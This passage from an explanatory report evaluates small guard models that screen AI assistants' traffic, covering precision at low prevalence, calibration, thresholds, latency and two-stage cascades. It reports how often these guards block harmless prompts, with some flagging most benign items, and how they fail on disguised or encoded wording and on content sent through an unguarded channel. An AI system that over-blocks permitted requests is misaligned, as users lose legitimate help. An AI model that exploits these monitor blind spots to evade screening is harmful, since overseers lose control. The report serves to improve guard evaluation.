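LoRA-Guard's categories are fixed at training, so a developer who changes the policy has to retrain it. Llama Guard is more flexible, because developers can edit the policy in its input. Inan and colleagues also adapt it by adding a few labelled examples to the input. GPT-OSS Safeguard is more flexible still, because OpenAI trained it to reason from whatever policy the developer supplies. Its two versions have 20 and 120 billion parameters, both above the range of small and mid-sized models.

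OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, before safeguard training | 32.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, before safeguard training | 32.5% |
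| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | 43.6% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 120B | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |

These scores look low partly because the measure is strict. A model that judged each of eight policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 43%. The differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves. Training raised the 20B model's score by 11.5 points, while the sixfold increase in size added 0.4 points before training and 2.7 after.

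Training on labelled examples still has advantages over giving a model a policy to read. On ToxicChat, OpenAI reports an F1 of 79.9 for the 20B model, while LoRA-Guard reached 77 with TinyLlama and 83 with Llama 3 8B after training on about 4,000 conversations. The evaluations were set up differently, so small gaps mean little, but a much smaller model can evidently come close. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform GPT-OSS Safeguard, and that GPT-OSS Safeguard's reasoning takes considerable time and computing power.

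### Do small models stop failing once trained?

Small guards trained for the task perform well on familiar material. A 0.6-billion-parameter guard scored 88 on TRACE's prompts, and a 1-billion-parameter guard beat GPT-4 on Meta's data. But most of the remaining disagreements with benchmark labels are real mistakes. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 such disagreements from an intermediate version of HaloGuard. They judged 67% to be model mistakes and attributed the rest to wrong labels or differences in policy.

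Training a guard to detect unsafe content also doesn't ensure that it can identify the type of harm. PolyGuard 8B had the highest F1 in TRACE for judging prompts, 91.2, but its F1 for choosing the right category was 16.6. On category choice, YuFeng-XGuard scored about 53 at both 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS Safeguard scored 62. Guards trained on other category lists are at a disadvantage on this measure, so PolyGuard's score may understate how well it can distinguish harms.

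Guard models can also do worse in languages other than English, even when their training data include those languages. Astroware's multilingual HaloGuard, trained on more than a million responses in 17 languages, missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English but 22.2% in Hindi, and its F1 fell from 87.1 to 64.2. In Exstill's test, Llama Guard 4's F1 on prompts dropped from 75.8 in English to 56.3 in the other five languages, while the smaller Polyglot guards lost less than two points. In TRACE, most guards scored slightly higher in Chinese than in English, but the Chinese prompts are not translations of the English ones and may be easier.

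Even the best guards can fail when wording is disguised. Wu and colleagues found that F1 on responses to prompts encoded to hide their meaning fell to 30 for PolyGuard 8B and 35 for YuFeng-XGuard 8B. Some of that drop may come from the measure, because F1 tends to be low when few items are unsafe, and a model that can't decode a prompt is unlikely to give a harmful answer.

LoRA-Guard provides the clearest test of what happens when both content and policy change, because Elesedy and colleagues trained each model on one of two datasets and tested it on the other.

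| Model | AUPRC, ToxicChat to OpenAI's dataset | AUPRC, OpenAI's dataset to ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.39 |

Training on ToxicChat transferred well, but training on OpenAI's dataset did not. ToxicChat contains jailbreaks and full exchanges, while OpenAI's dataset contains only prompts, so a guard trained on OpenAI's dataset had no examples of much of the content it was tested on. The scoring also makes OpenAI's dataset easier, because the researchers counted prompts with missing labels as harmful. This raises the share of harmful items, which raises the AUPRC of even a random ranking.

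When trained and tested on the same dataset, TinyLlama nearly matched Llama 3 8B. On unfamiliar data, it scored half as high as the larger model. Size may therefore matter most on data unlike the training examples, although Llama 3 8B's scores varied by 0.30 across three runs, more than the gap between the two models.

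## What happens when such a model guards real traffic?

Benchmarks often contain about as many unsafe items as harmless ones, but most of what real users write is harmless. Only about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, and the share may be far lower for an office assistant. When unsafe items are that rare, a guard with a moderate false-alarm rate flags many more harmless items than unsafe ones.

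### One unsafe item in a hundred

Suppose a guard checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are unsafe (a prevalence of 1%). The table applies the error rates that Hu measured in Safety-Flag. The two guard models' rates exclude the Ethics dataset.

| Model | Unsafe items caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 93 | 2,693 | 3.3% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 8,395 | 1.1% | 16% |
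| Mistral 7B | 90 | 3,990 | 2.2% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 | 1,495 | 4.7% | 85% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46 | 970 | 4.5% | 90% |
| WildGuard 7B | 89 | 1,297 | 6.4% | 87% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66 | 475 | 12.1% | 95% |

With π for the prevalence, the precision is

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

On Safety-Flag's balanced items, 77% of Gemma's flags are correct. When only 1% of items are unsafe, Gemma raises 29 false alarms for every unsafe item it catches, and Llama raises 91. Accuracy again doesn't help in choosing a model, since a guard that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate.

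When one item in 100 is unsafe, a guard that catches 90% of unsafe items needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct. The rarer the harm, the lower that rate must be. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision, the share of its interruptions that are correct, is 47.6% when one interaction in 100 is an attack, but would be only about 8% at one in 1,000. To bring precision back to 47.4%, the defence would have to interrupt only 0.1% of harmless interactions.

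### Live traffic is not a benchmark

These calculations assume that a model makes errors at the same rate in live traffic as on benchmark items, which is unlikely. Many of Safety-Flag's harmless items sound dangerous, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms.

The size of this effect differs between guards. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) scores each guard by subtracting the percentage of harmless prompts it blocks from the percentage of harmful prompts it blocks. One text guard scored 87 points with ordinary harmless prompts and 22 with deliberately difficult ones, while another scored 80 and 71. If the harmful prompts were the same both times, the difficult harmless prompts raised the false-alarm rate by 65 points for the first guard but only 9 for the second.

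A guard's false-alarm rate can vary even across plainly harmless material. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard for text and images. NVIDIA tested the guard on three general benchmarks, assuming all their content was safe, and found false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 3% and 6%. On 9,900 harmless items, the lowest rate would produce about 10 false alarms and the highest about 594.

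Evidence from real traffic is scarcer. *Bielik Guard* (2026) compares a small Polish guard with other guards on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users. Annotators judged each guard's flags under that guard's own policy, so a difference in policy can't explain a low score. Precision was 77.7% for Bielik Guard, which has 0.1 billion parameters, but 13.6% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 11.4% for Qwen3Guard 0.6B. The published rates imply that Bielik Guard and Qwen3Guard each flagged 66 harmful prompts, out of about 85 flags for Bielik Guard and about 581 for Qwen3Guard. The comparison focused on precision and false alarms, so it gives little indication of how many harmful prompts each guard missed.

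*Baszta* (2026), a paper on another Polish guard, warns against applying such a ranking to other data. Its own test sets are 43.7% and 100% harmful, and guards that flag a lot score well on them. The same guards have low precision on real prompts, of which only a few per cent are harmful.

### How much does a miss cost?

Whether 2,693 false alarms are too high a price for catching 93 unsafe items depends on the cost of each kind of error. Hu combines the two in one formula:

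R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

R is the expected loss per item, measured in false alarms, and λ is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. For Gemma, at a prevalence of 1% and λ = 50, R = 0.99 × 0.272 + 0.01 × 50 × 0.075 = 0.307, or 3,068 for 10,000 items. The table gives the total loss for 10,000 items at three values of λ.

| Model | λ = 10 | λ = 50 | λ = 100 |
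|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1,511 | 3,675 | 6,380 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,756 | 2,800 | 4,105 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2,768 | 3,068 | 3,443 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,092 | 4,500 | 5,010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,472 | 8,780 | 9,165 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 820 | 2,200 | 3,925 |
| WildGuard 7B | 1,406 | 1,842 | 2,387 |

Among the five general-purpose models, OLMo has the lowest cost up to a cost ratio of about 19, Qwen between about 19 and 64, and Gemma above about 64. Mistral and Llama never have the lowest cost, because Gemma makes both types of error less often than either of them.

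Hu recommends OLMo when no more than 5% of the content is harmful, but that comparison leaves out using no guard. At a prevalence of 1%, flagging nothing is better than using any of the five models until the ratio reaches about 20. By then Qwen is better than OLMo, so OLMo is not the best choice at any ratio. Llama Guard 3 is worth using from a ratio of about 7, and WildGuard is the best option in the table from about 35 to about 410. WildGuard's advantage is somewhat uncertain because its training data overlap with one of the test sets.

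All these break-even points are about ten times higher at a prevalence of 0.1%. A developer can lower them by making false alarms less harmful. For example, showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does much less damage than suspending their account.

### Thresholds and calibration

The costs above apply to each model's default threshold, and a different threshold may be cheaper. If *p* is the probability that an item is unsafe, flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and letting it through has an expected cost of λ*p*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

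*p* > 1 / (1 + λ)

If missing an unsafe item is 50 times as bad as flagging a safe one, the guard should flag anything with more than about a 2% chance of being unsafe. This rule works only if the guard's scores are well-calibrated probabilities. For example, predictions made with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time.

Hu took the probability of the chosen answer letter as the model's confidence, sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

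calibration error = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in a bin and *N* is the total. The error ranged from 0.127 for OLMo to 0.368 for Llama, and all the general-purpose models were overconfident. Llama's error was 0.030 on unsafe items but 0.730 on harmless ones, which it wrongly flagged with high confidence.

Temperature scaling reduces this overconfidence with a single number, *T*, for each model. The software takes the log-odds of flagging, *z* = ln(*P*(flag) / *P*(don't flag)), divides it by *T* and converts the result back into a probability:

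*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

Hu chose *T* on half of the items and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The best value was 2.7 for OLMo and 9.0 for Llama, so a confidence of 99% becomes about 85% for OLMo and 62% for Llama. Scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model, but changed no verdicts, because dividing by a positive number never moves a score across 50% or changes the order of the items. Llama still flags 85% of harmless texts at the default threshold.

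Scores calibrated on a balanced benchmark also need a correction for prevalence. If the unsafe and harmless items are otherwise similar to those in the test, the odds in live traffic are

live odds = test odds × π / (1 − π)

On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is unsafe. When only 1% of traffic is unsafe, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. If missing an unsafe item is 50 times as bad as flagging a safe one, flagging the item is still the better choice, but a developer who reads the score as "90% likely to be unsafe" will greatly underestimate how many flags are wrong.

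### Sending doubtful items to people

A developer can also use a model's confidence to decide which items a person should check. Hu removed each model's least confident answers, as if sending those items to a reviewer, and measured the error rate on the rest.

| Model | Error, all items | Error after removing the least confident 20% | Error after removing the least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
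| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

The least confident half of Gemma's judgments contained 76% of its errors. For OLMo the figure was 62%, not much better than the 50% expected from a random half, even though OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models. OLMo's low confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes, and temperature scaling can't fix that.

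Hu didn't test human reviewers, who also make mistakes. Few services could have people read half of their traffic, but reviewing only the flagged items takes less work. At 30 seconds per item, OLMo's flags from the 10,000 items would take about 8 hours, Gemma's 23 and Llama's 71. Reviewers can then correct false alarms, but they would never see the 54 unsafe items that OLMo let through.

Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that human reviewers often have more cases than they can handle. They suggest using language models to summarise long evidence, which could shorten each review but would not reduce the number of false alarms.

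### Reasoning can make a strict threshold less useful

When harm is rare, a guard needs a very low false-alarm rate, so its average accuracy may be a poor guide to its usefulness. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested this for models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They trained Llama 3 8B on the GuardReasoner dataset, which contains reasoning as well as labels, and ran it on nine safety test sets with and without the reasoning step.

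With reasoning and the default threshold, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe items and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When the researchers raised the threshold until the false-alarm rate was at most 1%, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe items. Without reasoning, it caught 40.0% at that false-alarm rate. Among 10,000 items with 100 unsafe ones, both versions would raise about 99 false alarms, but the model would catch about 14 unsafe items with reasoning and 40 without it.

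Reasoning generally raised accuracy in the study, but it also pushed scores towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong. In one case, the probability Llama 8B gave that a safe prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. A threshold strict enough to remove a false alarm like that would also remove many correct flags.

This doesn't conflict with Hu's result that a reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B raised far fewer false alarms than the ordinary one. Hu compared the models at their default thresholds, while Chegini and colleagues compared detection at the same low false-alarm rate. A developer who can't adjust the threshold may be better off with the reasoning model.

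The source of the confidence score also matters. For QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, using the probability of the verdict token gave a detection rate of 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it, again at 1% false alarms. When the model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the rates were 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. Models tend to state only a few numbers, which makes it hard to set a threshold precisely. Hu found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, but token probabilities were better at ranking errors for all six general-purpose models. Token probabilities, where available, are therefore the better choice for a developer who needs a strict threshold.

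Chegini and colleagues also averaged the scores from the two modes, which requires running the model twice. They tested this on hallucination detection, where the model checks whether an answer agrees with its source documents. On one dataset, at a 1% false-alarm rate, QwQ-32B detected 26.6% of hallucinations without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the averaged scores. Reasoning helped on that dataset, so its effect depends on the task.

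### The delay on every request

A guard slows down a service even when it makes no mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, published in 2026, compares guards on speed as well as on detection and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate). NVIDIA was a partner in the project, and the comparison included several of its guard models. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently.

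The company ran every guard on the same 7,232 prompts from WildGuard's test set, ToxicChat and XSTest. It found that some guards catch more unsafe prompts but also block more safe ones, and it recommends choosing a guard based on which error would harm the product more. A guard that blocks fewer safe prompts might suit a creative writing tool, while one that catches more unsafe prompts might suit a service for children.

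The headline score is a poor predictor of performance on live traffic. It averages the F1 scores from the three datasets equally, so the 450 XSTest prompts, 44% of them unsafe, count as much as the 5,083 ToxicChat prompts. The company did not test the guards on assistants' responses.

Artificial Analysis timed complete answers to 450 prompts, sending one request at a time. The open models ran on fast data-centre chips (B200-class), so the times don't show how a guard would perform on a phone or a busy server. The delay also depends on whether the guard checks the prompt or the response. A service can check a prompt while the assistant works on its reply, but it may have to hold back a response until the guard has finished. If a guard that reasons takes too long for that, the developer may have to use it on only part of the traffic.

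### A cheap screen and a stronger judge

Many services could reduce both cost and false alarms by checking traffic in two stages. A small, fast guard screens everything, and a stronger model judges only the items that the screen flags. If the judge has the last word, the rates multiply:

final detection rate = screen's detection rate × judge's detection rate

final false-alarm rate = screen's false-alarm rate × judge's false-alarm rate

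The table assumes a hypothetical judge that confirms 90% of the unsafe items it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones it receives. The traffic is again 10,000 items, 100 of them unsafe.

| Screen | Items sent to the judge | Unsafe items caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 1,386 | 80 | 65 | 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2,785 | 83 | 135 | 38% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1,016 | 41 | 49 | 46% |
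| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,487 | 83 | 420 | 17% |

The judge removes most of the false alarms but can't recover anything the screen missed, so OLMo's low detection rate limits the whole system. Llama, by contrast, sends 85% of the traffic to the judge, which leaves little reason to have a screen. A real judge may do worse than this one, because the harmless items that the screen wrongly flags are likely to be harder than average to classify.

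*PGuard* (2026) describes a guard built into the assistant's own model, which flagged 0.215% of responses to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Only those responses would need to go to a separate reasoning guard. The built-in guard added 3.6% to the cost of serving text, whereas running a second large guard on everything raised it to as much as 2.7 times the original. Live traffic probably contains more doubtful cases than Alpaca, so it would cost more to check.

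The screen can instead send the judge any items it classifies with low confidence, whether or not it flagged them. The judge can then correct some misses as well as false alarms. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) tested a 147-million-parameter screen with YuFeng-XGuard 8B as the judge. When the screen sent on 43% of prompts and 35% of responses, the pair reached an F1 of 77.4 on prompts and 65.0 on responses. Sending 62% and 58% raised these scores to 81.1 and 70.2. Live traffic may contain more easy cases than the benchmark, so the judge might be needed less often.

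The rule for "unsure" needs as much care as the threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) forwards every item whose score is within a set margin of the threshold. For toxic text, the threshold was 0.15, so a margin of 0.15 covered every score from 0 to 0.30. Most of the traffic fell in that range, and the average delay was 75 milliseconds, compared with 59 for a margin of 0.05.

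Overconfidence is a more serious risk because it is harder to notice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a badly calibrated screen may keep hard cases it can't handle, causing accuracy to fall without warning. A screen that is confident in its misses, as OLMo often is, will not pass them on.

The screen can be a probe on a model's activations instead of a separate language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work in which such a probe screened traffic for a language-model classifier. The combination kept most of the classifier's performance and needed little more computation than the probe alone. OpenAI also checks content in stages, according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. Smaller classifiers select which content its internal Safety Reasoner assesses, and the reasoner sometimes runs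 in the background so that users don't have to wait. A background check can stop a conversation from continuing, but the user may already have read the harmful text.

### Testing on one's own traffic

A sample of the service's own traffic is the best check on these assumptions. False alarms are easy to measure because nearly everything in the sample is harmless, but misses are much harder to measure. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 3,000 items contains only about 30 unsafe ones. If the guard catches 27 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

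Checking only the items that the guard let through can be even more misleading. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 random items that Gemma passed and finds nothing unsafe. Up to about 1% of all passed items could still be unsafe. In the earlier example, Gemma passes 7,215 items, so it could miss 72 unsafe items while catching 93, a detection rate of only 56%. Developers therefore need to add known unsafe examples to the test, including the kinds of harm they most want to stop, and keep those results separate from the random sample.

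The test should also cover every channel through which users can send content. *0%, 45%, or 99%* reports that two text-only guards blocked none of 300 inputs, 100 of them harmful, when the content arrived through a different channel. A test with only harmless inputs would have shown no errors for either guard.

Harmless traffic is also useful for setting a guard's threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets thresholds by the false-alarm rate on real conversations from WildChat. The original guard could catch as many harmful requests as fine-tuned versions caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only with a threshold low enough to raise its own rate to between 5% and 10%.

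### What an evaluation should report

Mozilla.ai's page *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two guard scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing software. Few published comparisons meet that standard. To let a developer predict how a guard will behave in a particular service, an evaluation needs to give:

- the detection rate and false-alarm rate side by side, with the number of unsafe and harmless items behind each and a margin of error
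- the source of the harmless items, with separate results for ordinary ones and for those that sound dangerous
- the expected prevalence, and the precision over a plausible range around it
- the threshold, how the researchers chose it, and the detection rate at a fixed low false-alarm rate such as 1%
- the harm policy in the guard's input, the policy behind the labels, and the treatment of verdicts such as "controversial"
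- the exact prompt and model version, including any compression, with the effect of swapping the answer options if the guard is a prompted classifier
- the number of unreadable answers and refusals, and how the researchers counted them
- results for each type of harm and each language, including how often the guard names the wrong harm
- any overlap between the guard's training data and the test
- the delay on stated hardware under a realistic load and, for a system with several stages, the share of items that reaches each stage

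Measuring the false-alarm rate takes more harmless items than most benchmarks contain. Safety-Flag has about 100 in each dataset, so a single false alarm is a rate of about 1%. Distinguishing a rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes several thousand harmless items.
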